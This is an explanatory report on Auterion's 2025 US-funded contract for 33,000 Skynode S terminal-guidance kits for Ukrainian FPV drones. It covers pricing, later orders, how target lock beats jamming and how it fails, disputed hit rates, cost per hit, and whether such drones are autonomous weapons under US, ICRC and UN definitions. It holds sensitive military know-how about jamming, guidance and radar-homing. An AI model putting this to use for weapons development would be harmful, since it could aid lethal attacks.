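# Auterion's 2025 contract to supply 33,000 Skynode S guidance kits to Ukraine

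## What the contract covered and what followed

Auterion, which makes software and on-board computers for drones, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 "strike kits" under a contract with the US Department of Defense worth about $50 million. The core of each kit is Skynode S, a board smaller than a human hand that combines a flight controller with a computer running vision software. Once a pilot has marked a target in the drone's video, the software can steer the drone the rest of the way, even if the radio link fails.

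The Financial Times first reported the contract on 27 July, quoting Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier. Ukrainian outlets covered it the same weekend, including The Kyiv Independent in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI drone kits under US defense deal*. Auterion (2025) gave the same quantity and price in a release on 28 July. Meier said the company had already shipped "thousands" of its systems to Ukraine and that the new order increased that support more than tenfold. Taken literally, this means Auterion had previously shipped 3,300 kits or fewer.

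American military aid funded the contract. According to Katsimon (2025), in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*, Auterion signed directly with the Pentagon, and the contract was unrelated to the drone "mega-deal" that Presidents Zelensky and Trump were discussing that month.

### Why drones fail close to the target

The kits are meant for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera. In Ukraine, pilots usually crash them into targets as flying bombs. The pilot relies on radio both to receive the video and to send commands to the drone.

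Jamming means broadcasting radio noise to drown out such signals. An attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards people who often have a jammer. The closer it gets to them, the less power the jammer needs to break the control link, according to a 2024 Breaking Defense article that an Argentine defence university reposted as UNDEF's *Skynode S*. In *Auterion's Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming* (Magill, 2024), Meier said that every trench, tank and vehicle in Ukraine has a jammer, so the pilot also loses the video as the drone closes in on a tank. The link can fail even without a jammer, because as the drone descends, trees, buildings and eventually the curve of the earth come between it and its pilot.

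A small drone also carries only a small charge, so a near miss achieves little. The pilot therefore has to be most precise in the last few hundred metres, where the connection is least reliable. Breaking Defense (2025) added that the pilot may be exhausted, frightened or badly trained.

### The company

Auterion grew out of a student project. In 2008 Meier, a master's student at ETH Zurich, set out to make a drone fly itself by computer vision. The parts he needed did not exist, so he recruited 14 fellow students to build them. According to Auterion's company history, the team, called Pixhawk, won a European competition for indoor autonomous flight in 2009 and released its software as open source. Two years later they threw out the code and electronics and started again, this time producing the flight-control software PX4. Drone makers still widely use PX4, the Pixhawk autopilot hardware,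 and MAVLink, a protocol that carries messages between a drone and its ground station.

Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in 2017 to build a business on this work. It began with commercial drones and later turned to defence. The company started in Switzerland and at one point had its headquarters in Moorpark, California, before moving them to Arlington, Virginia, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Auterion HQ Relocation to DC Area Moves Company Closer to Government*. It also has large offices in Munich and Zurich, so some articles call it "US-Swiss" and others "US-German".

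Auterion sells the board and operating system to drone makers rather than building drones itself, and the 2025 contract followed that pattern. Ukraine was to receive kits that still had to be mounted on airframes. Meier presented this as an advantage because the kits would go into drones that Ukrainian factories were already making.

### Price and scale

The $50 million contract works out to about $1,515 per kit, well above the price Auterion was quoting a year earlier. When the company launched Skynode S in June 2024, it advertised "combat drones at the cost of smartphones" (Auterion, 2024). The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use* gave the system's price as a mid-three-digit dollar amount, with a special "Ukraine Aid" rate also available. Assuming a price of $500, 33,000 boards would cost $16.5 million, a third of the contract.

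The Kyiv Independent reported that each kit also included a camera and a radio, which explains some of the difference. Software licences, spare parts, training and support could account for more, but a price rise would fit the figures equally well, and Auterion has published no breakdown. It is safer to treat $1,515 as what the Pentagon paid per kit for the whole package than as the price of a Skynode S.

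The single American contract for 33,000 kits was to provide more than three times as many AI-guided drones as Ukraine is known to have ordered in all of 2024. Kyiv contracted for nearly 2 million drones that year, of which only 10,000, about half of one percent, definitely used AI guidance, though the true number may be higher. Breaking Defense took these figures from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the analyst Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS.

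The order for 33,000 kits equals less than 2 percent of the number of drones Kyiv contracted for in 2024. Ukraine planned to acquire 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed in Espreso's *Pentagon taps Auterion for massive AI drone boost to Ukraine* (2025), which works out to one Auterion kit for every 136 drones. The great majority of Ukrainian pilots would still steer by hand until impact or until they lost the video feed.

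Some coverage also called the deal a record. McNabb (2025), in *Auterion Wins $50M Pentagon Contract to Deliver 33,000 AI‑Driven Drone Strike Kits*, described it as the largest Western drone deal by unit count but gave no source for the ranking. UNN's *Ukraine to receive tens of thousands of AI drone kits* paraphrased Meier as saying it was the largest delivery of such systems ever. Auterion did not claim a record in its release. Meier himself used the word "unprecedented", and in the remarks that the Ukrainian outlets quoted, he was describing his company's increase from thousands of kits to tens of thousands.

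Counting units also overstates an order for kits, because a circuit board not yet fitted to a drone counts the same as a finished aircraft. By McNabb's measure, the record still stood after March 2026, when the Pentagon announced an order for 30,000 drones from 11 vendors under its Drone Dominance programme. It lasted at most two weeks short of a year, because Auterion itself broke it by 13 July 2026 with an order for 50,000 drones. *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech* (Sawers, 2026) cites Meier as saying that this contract alone exceeds Drone Dominance.

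### What the kits were for, and whether they arrived

Accounts of the 2025 contract differ on two important points, one of which is the delivery date. Katsimon and the Kyiv Independent, both relying on the Financial Times, wrote that Ukraine would have all 33,000 kits by the end of 2025, and Katsimon attributed the date to Meier. In a release the next day, Auterion said only that shipments would begin in 2025. Both statements can be true only if all the kits shipped within about five months. The release does not support citing the year-end date as a term of the contract.

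The other disagreement concerns the target. Russia was then sending hundreds of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, at a time against Ukrainian cities, and on 9 July it had launched more than 700 aerial weapons. Zelensky had just announced a plan to produce enough interceptor drones to launch 1,000 a day. Several reporters tied the Auterion contract to this. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost*, the kits were primarily for interceptors that would hunt Shaheds. Katsimon also introduced them as help against large-scale Russian drone attacks.

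Auterion sold the kits for attacking ground targets, and describing them as equipment for interceptor drones is probably a mistake. The company said they turned manually flown drones into weapons that could follow and hit moving targets from up to one kilometre away, and Reuters, as relayed by Espreso, referred to strike drones. Meier had said in 2024 that the system might soon be able to intercept other drones, and the software then running on Skynode S was called "Track and Intercept", which probably added to the confusion. But Auterion was only entering the interceptor business a year after the contract, when Meier was interviewed for *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026). A Ukrainian workshop could still try a kit on an interceptor.

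Neither Auterion nor the outlets that relayed the Financial Times report named the Pentagon office that placed the contract. Without the office's name, it is harder to tell which budget funded the contract and where auditors might have recorded deliveries.

The available public sources do not confirm that all 33,000 kits reached Ukraine. Auterion did not mention them in its April and July 2026 releases about its later Ukrainian contracts. Sawers's list of what the company had done over the preceding year included a €130 million funding round, a live-fire test and a joint venture, but not the kits. These omissions prove little, since neither a supplier nor an army at war has much reason to publish what reached the front and when. Meier told Biggs in July 2026 that Auterion's total for the year was more than 100,000 systems. The two contracts that Biggs names add up to about 55,000, leaving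 some 45,000 unexplained. The Pentagon kits could be among them if deliveries ran into 2026, but Meier did not say so.

### German money and complete drones

Auterion's next large Ukrainian contracts had German funding and were for whole aircraft. In February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference, the company set up a joint venture with Airlogix, a Ukrainian drone maker. Two months later, Auterion (2026) announced the venture's first contract from Germany, for thousands of heavy strike drones to be built in Germany for the Ukrainian forces. Airlogix contributes the airframes and Auterion the software.

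Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix began producing drones near Munich in September 2026, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). The order stood at more than 5,000 drones of two models, one for medium range and one that can fly up to 1,500 km. Both are much bigger weapons than an FPV drone. Militarnyi, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, valued the order at about €300 million. That works out to just under €60,000 per drone. The total is not an official figure, as the aviation site aero.de attributed the same sum to industry circles in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026). The two companies expect to finish by the middle of 2027.

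The closer successor to the 2025 contract is a larger order that broke its record. On 13 July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall announced that they had begun delivering 50,000 of SkyFall's Shrike FPV drones, each with a Skynode S already installed (Auterion, 2026). A later software update can add swarming, in which several drones share information and divide up tasks. Meier put the order's value at roughly €90 million, or €1,800 (about $2,050) per drone, including ground control stations and programme overhead.

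That price was about $535 more than the roughly $1,515 per kit in the Pentagon's 2025 deal, which included no drones. A year later, the higher price covered the kit, the drone to carry it and a share of a ground station. Either the kit had become much cheaper or the first contract paid for a good deal besides hardware. The comparison is rough because it involves two currencies and two buyers whose terms are not public, but it suggests that $1,515 was not simply the cost of the board and its accessories.

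Auterion said only that "a European NATO nation" was paying for the Shrikes. Sources told Sawers that the nation was Germany, and a defence source told Rozouvan the same (*Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, 2026). Rozouvan also reported that Skynode S is fitted to the drones in Germany. The identification looks sound, although it relies on unnamed sources.

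The order was apparently complete by 20 November 2026. Meier said that day that SkyFall and Auterion had delivered more than 50,000 drones with terminal guidance (automatic steering in the last part of the flight) to Ukrainian units, according to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture* (2026). That would mean they delivered the whole order in a little over four months, which is plausible because production was largely finished when the partners announced the order in July. But the count is the companies' own, and it covers only Shrikes, so it doesn't show what happened to the 33,000 kits.

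Meier made the remark on the occasion of a signing in Berlin, in front of Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the Ukrainian prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi. The two companies announced only that they intended to found a joint venture, which would build drones for Ukraine in a new German factory, beyond the reach of Russian air strikes. It would start with the Shrike and later add interceptors and longer-range strike drones. An industry source told Reuters that Germany would help pay for the factory and commit to orders, with support in the hundreds of millions of euros, according to EconoTimes' *SkyFall, Auterion Plan German Drone Factory To Supply Ukraine* (2026). The German government had not yet published a figure or announced a purchase, and the partners had not disclosed the factory's location, output or opening date.

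## How the kit guides a drone, and how well such guidance works

As in any other FPV attack, the pilot of a drone with a strike kit flies by hand until the target comes into view. The kit helps little against jamming before then, because the software has no target to follow if the radio link breaks.

Meier told Magill that the pilot next marks the target on the video feed and switches the system into terminal-guidance mode, and the drone then tracks the target even if it moves. "You just have to tap on the screen," he said. From this target lock until impact, the onboard computer looks for the marked object in each new camera frame, and the flight controller steers towards it. The camera and computer are both on the drone, so this last stretch needs neither a radio link nor GPS.

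A person finds the target, judges what it is and decides to attack it. The software then follows the marked target and flies the drone. CSIS watched a demonstration of a comparable Ukrainian module, made by The Fourth Law, in which the pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour after the software locks on to the target, but only while the pilot's link to the drone lasts.

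The guidance is immune to jamming and independent of GPS only after the drone has locked onto its target. Meier said in 2024 that it "can't be jammed, doesn't rely on GPS" (The Defense Post, 2024). Auterion's launch release from that June exists in two versions. One calls the software immune to jamming without qualification, while the other makes the defensible claim that it is immune during the terminal approach.

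How much terminal guidance helps depends on where the jammers are. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from farther out can fly through that zone. Russia also jams much larger areas with more powerful equipment, and terminal guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link before its target is in sight. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a paper from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's 2024 complaint that jammers along the front line, rather than beside the target, were cutting links soon after launch.

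### Navigation and target recognition

Navigation without GPS, which determines a drone's position, is one of two other functions often called "AI" or "autonomy". Ukraine's long-range strike drones, for instance, compare what their cameras see with stored satellite and terrain data, along routes that can have more than 1,000 waypoints. An FPV pilot who can see the ground doesn't need this. Target lock is easily confused with navigation because CSIS discusses it under "autonomous navigation" and Ukrainian soldiers call it "last-mile navigation".

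Automatic target recognition software searches the picture for possible targets on its own. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR, for example, detects vehicles and infantry from about a kilometre away. The Fourth Law treats all these functions as separate stages of development. It began with last-mile guidance, and its plan puts automatic targeting third and navigation without GPS fourth.

In the software, following a target and recognising one can overlap. Basic systems track a patch of visual contrast and need no training, while newer ones classify the object in order to stay on it, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). A tracker that can recognise a truck uses much the same technique as a system that searches for trucks. But with the tracker, a pilot has chosen the target, which matters when deciding whether the drone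 counts as an autonomous weapon.

### How a lock fails

A tracker that follows a patch of pixels doesn't recognize the vehicle in it. When a truck drives into shadow or under trees, the patch changes or disappears, and the software may lose the truck or start tracking something else. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

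Recognising the object should help, and The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, counts this among the biggest improvements in his product, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. But Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He finds guidance most useful once a target is already burning and easy to see, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

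Poor cameras make both kinds of tracker worse. Many FPV drones still use analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, despite its low resolution. One developer told ISW's sources in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, but that November a pilot with the call sign Mex said his system could adjust to a car from two or three kilometres away (Pavlov and Hunder (2025), *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). Either the equipment differs a great deal or one of the distances is wrong.

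Rain can blur the image from a working camera. In a test in western Ukraine, light rain sent a drone called the D4 off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and found the target car. The D4 was using image matching over a longer distance, and an FPV drone in its last few hundred metres would not have that much time to recover.

Moving vehicles are another problem, though makers advertise the ability to hit them. CSIS reports that VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade who had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against a vehicle on uneven ground. Even after a successful lock, a drone may not destroy its target. CSIS's interviewees expected drones to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily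 its weakest point.

### Reported hit rates

Auterion made its boldest claims when it launched Skynode S in 2024. According to The Decoder, Meier said that guided drones had hit 100 percent of their targets in their first uses in Ukraine, against 20 to 40 percent for manually flown drones whose links were jammed. He did not expect the figure to stay that high. Auterion claimed an increase "from 20% to over 90%" in one version of its launch release and gave no numbers in the other. None of these statements included the number of flights or a definition of a hit, so they are best read as marketing.

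CSIS offers the broadest estimate. Its interviewees, who came from several military organisations and companies, agreed on a success rate of around 10 to 20 percent without guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures are informed opinion rather than results from a trial of guided and unguided drones against similar targets, and some of the interviewees make such systems for a living. The study's summary, that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, also doesn't fit these figures very well, because the midpoints of the two ranges, 15 and 75 percent, differ by a factor of five.

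The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, while highly skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50 percent. If guidance raised every pilot's rate to 75 percent, those now at 10 to 15 percent would hit at least five times as often, while those at 50 percent would hit 1.5 times as often.

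Azhnyuk gave similar figures. He told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results from one brigade, his company's module had raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, reports weaker combat results for the company's TFL-1 module. All of the first 10 test launches hit their targets, but only about half of the Nemesis brigade's first 20 combat strikes with the module succeeded.

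These samples are tiny. Ten hits out of ten could come from a true hit rate of about 70 percent, and ten out of twenty from a rate of roughly 27 to 73 percent. Still, the brigade's result is the most informative because it comes from a user in combat and includes the failures.

Part of the disagreement may come from people counting different things. A strike succeeds only if the drone reaches a position where it can lock onto the target and the guidance then works. If 60 percent of drones get that far and the software hits with 90 percent of those, the maker can truthfully advertise a 90 percent hit rate even though only 54 percent of the unit's launches hit. A rate of 75 percent per launch requires at least three-quarters of all drones to survive jamming, breakdowns and enemy fire until they lock on, which is difficult at the front.

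Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she told the Kyiv Independent. The same caution applies to newer claims. For example, in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, the president of the American company Shield AI gave a rate of 75 percent or more "in real conflicts" for munitions using its Hivemind software.

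No independent hit rate for Skynode S was publicly known as of 2026. Auterion had sent about 40,000 units to Ukraine before its July 2026 order, according to Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026). That should be more than enough to measure a hit rate, but Auterion gave no figure in its July release. The release listed targets that the Shrike drone had destroyed, including a helicopter. However, the list covers the Shrike's past combat record, and deliveries under the new order had only just begun, so it does not show how much Skynode S improves the drone.

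### What front-line users report

The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, is a different product from Auterion's kit. It is a larger drone that can propose targets for a pilot to confirm. Its problems are relevant here because many of them arose before guidance could begin. For DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter accompanied a crew near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start on the catapult, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. After launch, clouds made navigation difficult and the crew aborted the flight. On its next mission, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck.

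The newspaper Die Welt had earlier quoted soldiers who said that many HX-2s were unfit to fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that few hit their targets. Helsing rejected those reports and told DW that the drone had not yet flown often enough at the front to judge its performance there. It did not answer a question about the current hit rate. A sergeant in the same unit said that Helsing's older HF-1 had also begun badly, but that it now hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after the company acted on soldiers' feedback.

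Early failures had a lasting effect on the wider market for AI guidance. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian guidance company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and said units configured them badly. Sakharchuk competes with such firms, but his account fits the reluctance that pilots described in 2025.

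Many units chose fibre-optic drones instead. These trail a thin cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former head of Ukraine's AI committee, considered them far more effective than AI targeting. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

Guidance has nevertheless spread. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that adopting it on short-range FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026 has largely solved the jamming problem. This is a strong claim, and widespread use does not show how often guided drones hit their targets, but the spread of guidance does make the harshest verdicts of early 2025 look dated. Mex said that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without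 guidance.

### Cost per hit

The average cost of one hit is the cost of a drone, including its guidance kit, divided by its hit rate. The table gives this cost for an FPV drone assumed to cost $500, plus either the Pentagon's $1,515 kit or a Ukrainian module at $70, the approximate price the Kyiv Independent gave for The Fourth Law's product.

| Drone | Cost per drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
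|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unguided, typical pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Unguided, skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| With $1,515 kit | $2,015 | 75% | $2,687 |
| With $1,515 kit | $2,015 | 50% | $4,030 |
| With $70 module | $570 | 75% | $760 |
| With $70 module | $570 | 50% | $1,140 |

For the typical pilot, the $1,515 kit pays for itself only if guided drones hit more than about 60 percent of the time. CSIS's estimate is above that threshold, but the Nemesis brigade's early result is not. The kit can't pay for itself on drone cost alone for the skilled pilot, because even a guided drone that never missed would cost $2,015 per hit, more than that pilot spends per hit without guidance. Drones with the cheap module would cost less per hit than either pilot's unguided drones even at a 50 percent hit rate, provided that the module works about as well as the expensive kit. Nobody has published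 a comparison that would show whether it does.

The calculation also explains why pilots often prefer a new drone to a costly add-on, as Euromaidan Press reported. Four plain drones cost $2,000, almost the same as one drone with the $1,515 kit. If each plain drone has an independent 40 percent chance of hitting, a skilled pilot has an 87 percent chance of at least one hit with four. For a typical pilot, at 15 percent per drone, that chance is only 48 percent, so the single guided drone would do better if it really hits 75 percent of the time.

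The calculation leaves out some of the kit's advantages. A hundred hits take about 667 flights at a 15 percent hit rate but only 133 at 75 percent, which saves pilots' time and gives the enemy fewer chances to find them. Training is also shorter, since CSIS found that soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in a day or less. The $1,515 includes a camera and a radio, which the $500 drone already has, so adding the two prices overstates the cost somewhat. However, the calculation also treats every hit as equal, although one that only damages a tank may require another drone.

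The largest omission from this calculation is that jamming can make drones fail together. If a jammer protects a target, all four plain drones may fail for the same reason, and the chances above no longer apply. Where every manual attack fails, sending more plain drones won't produce a hit, and a working kit may be worth far more than $1,515.

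## Whether a drone with the kit is an autonomous weapon

Auterion has described the kit inconsistently. When the company launched Skynode S in 2024, Meier said "We're not picking targets autonomously", because doing so would raise different ethical questions. In that interview, which UNDEF reposted, he said a human chooses the target and everything after that is "fully automated". He also compared the kit to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that guides itself once a soldier has picked the target. "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous," he said, according to The Decoder. A year later, in its release on the 33,000 kits, Auterion wrote that they turn manually flown drones into "autonomous weapons systems capable of AI-driven targeting".

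Meier's description fits the product better. The release goes on to claim only that the drones can "track and engage" moving targets, and tracking starts after somebody has chosen a target. In July 2026, Auterion said the Shrike drones were getting terminal guidance and did not announce any software for choosing targets.

The 2025 wording may be loose. CSIS found that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainians often use the term for any unmanned vehicle with basic automatic navigation or targeting. But the Pentagon, which was paying for the kits, defines the term exactly.

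### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon has to do both to qualify, and it still qualifies if an operator is watching and can stop it.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role. A specific target group might be one formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

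This category allows software to find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot, and provide "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets". The operator must keep control over which targets to attack.

The category also includes "fire and forget" munitions and homing munitions that lock on after launch. These may begin searching for a target when nobody can see what their sensors detect. Their users must therefore follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator selected. The basket is the area in which the weapon's sensor can detect a target when it switches on.

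Under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar approval before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, and neither do some autonomous ones, mostly defensive and non-lethal systems. The directive applies to the Pentagon's own purchases and operations and does not bind Ukrainian troops.

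These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit operators' judgement (Gallego (2026)). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

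In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person still launches the weapon, but the weapon triggers the strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

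The newest definition comes from a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still meets the definition if people set the parameters of its targets in advance or use it only to destroy objects.

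The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that they had revised this wording several times before adopting their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations, he explained that the final version depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves and a class of targets within which the system picks. The definition covers a system that picks within a class. The text is a working description and not law.

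In the kit's basic use, the pilot selects the target and the software only engages it, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the American, ICRC or UN group definition. The American term for it is "semi-autonomous".

Adding the kit may bring a drone under the directive. The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, and this exemption probably covers an ordinary FPV drone that a pilot flies into its target.

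Meier's comparison with the Javelin is also sound, although a Javelin gunner normally locks on before firing and the drone's pilot does so after launch. The pilot is looking through the drone's own camera when locking on, so the software never has to search an area that no person has checked.

### Where the line gets harder to draw

The answer can change when something goes wrong or the software performs more of the tasks. The table applies the three definitions to such cases.

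| Case | US directive | ICRC | UN group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock slips to another vehicle | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless the software can pick a replacement |
| The target surrenders after the link is lost | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The software proposes, the pilot confirms | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The drone attacks any radar of a listed type | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
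| The same drone, aimed at one known radar | Semi-autonomous | Arguable | Autonomous |
| An operator gives a swarm its individual targets | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A swarm picks targets within a class | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

If the tracker loses a tank behind some trees and instead follows and hits a civilian van that nobody chose, the strike is an "unintended engagement" under the directive. The drone remains semi-autonomous because its makers and users intended it to hit only what the pilot marked. The other two definitions lead to much the same answer if the software was just following a patch of pixels, since it missed the tank without identifying the van as anything.

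A drone is harder to classify if its tracker recognises objects. If the tracker loses one truck and the software lets it look for another, it is selecting a target from a class, which makes the drone autonomous by the UN group's capability test. The American definitions overlap in this case because an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone could fit both definitions if it is able to choose a new truck but its makers never intended it to.

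It therefore matters what the kit does after losing a lock. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended, within the right time and area, must break it off or ask for new input. A jammed drone can't ask for input, so it would have to break off. In its 2025 and 2026 releases, Auterion did not explain whether a drone that loses its lock aborts, keeps flying straight or searches again.

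#### A surrender after the link is lost

If the crew of a marked vehicle climbs out with their hands up after jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack and may not even see them. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions, because a person selected the target, whether or not anyone can later reverse that choice.

An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell does not normally chase a moving vehicle. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to fly the full kilometre that Auterion advertises, long enough for the vehicle's crew to surrender or for civilians to come close. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, whatever the weapon's category.

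The UN group's December 2025 draft would have states ensure that they can deactivate autonomous weapons in time, or that the weapons can disable or destroy themselves. Because a drone with the kit falls outside the definition, that safeguard would not apply to it. This seems to be a gap, because a pilot who has lost the link has no more control over the drone than the user of an autonomous weapon.

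#### Software that proposes targets

Some systems, like Helsing's HX-2, propose targets for the pilot to approve. The directive permits this in a semi-autonomous weapon, which may cue "potential targets to operators". Such a system also falls outside the UN group's and the ICRC's definitions of an autonomous weapon, because a human intervenes after the software identifies a target and before it can engage. So even if Auterion meant such a feature by "AI-driven targeting", its kits would not be autonomous weapons.

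That conclusion depends on the pilot having to approve the attack. If the drone attacks unless the pilot objects within a few seconds, it is selecting its own targets under supervision, which makes it autonomous under the directive. If a switch can turn off the approval step, the drone has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Weapons with both modes also go through the senior review for autonomous weapons, again with exceptions.

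None of the definitions depends on how carefully the pilot looks before approving. The drone is classified the same way whether a tired pilot accepts every box on the screen or an attentive one studies each vehicle. In its draft, the UN group asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, but this also applies only to weapons that already count as autonomous.

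#### Homing on any radar of a listed type

In the same 2024 interview in which Meier ruled out picking targets autonomously, he discussed an upgrade that could come close to doing so. Auterion was working on software that would let Skynode S home in on radio and radar signals instead of using the camera. According to Breaking Defense, users could load a library of enemy transmissions, launch the drone in the general direction of a radar, jammer or communications post, and leave it to find and destroy the source. Expensive missiles such as the American HARM have had this ability since the 1980s.

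A drone sent to attack whichever radar in its library it finds is autonomous under the directive, because a type of target is not a specific target group. It also meets the ICRC's definition, because the library is a target profile and the user does not know which radar the drone will hit. It meets the UN group's definition too, even though a person compiled the library.

The definitions give different answers when the operator already knows of a particular radar and launches the drone so that only that radar is likely to be in range when the sensor switches on. The directive treats the drone as a lock-on-after-launch munition, which makes this use semi-autonomous. Under the UN group's reading, the drone is still autonomous because it could have picked another radar by itself. The ICRC's definition could support either classification, since the user chose the target but a match with a general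 profile triggers the strike.

Meier could defend the upgrade by pointing out that armed forces have accepted such missiles for decades. But the upgrade would go further than a Javelin, and that was where his "serious concerns" began. Auterion did not mention the upgrade in its releases on the 2025 kits or the Shrikes, and there is no public sign that either has it.

### Nemyx and the swarming update

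Auterion's swarming software, Nemyx, lets one person direct several drones at once. The company tested it with live weapons at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026. One operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three separate targets, according to *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026). The operator could assign objectives and authorise lethal force. This account comes from Auterion, and the swarm was small.

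If the operator picked the three targets and the software only worked out which drone should take which, each drone was semi-autonomous. If an operator sent a larger swarm against a particular column of tanks, those drones would also be semi-autonomous, even if they divided up the tanks among themselves, because a person had selected the group of targets. The UN group's chair gave a similar example, a formation that the attackers themselves have identified.

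If the operator instead ordered the swarm to destroy any armoured vehicle in a certain area, the software would decide which objects were armoured vehicles and which of them to hit, and the swarm would be autonomous by all three definitions. "Assign objectives" could describe either kind of order. In Florida the operator authorised lethal effects, which suggests semi-autonomous use if the authorisation covered particular targets and not the whole mission.

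The UN group's wording leaves some room for argument. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) says that the group's chair restored the word "identify" to the draft alongside "select and engage" and tried to address the worry that this would narrow the definition. A government could argue that its operators identify a field full of enemy vehicles and that the swarm only selects among them. Whether the vehicles are a group the operators determined or a class the software picks from depends on how closely the operators looked.

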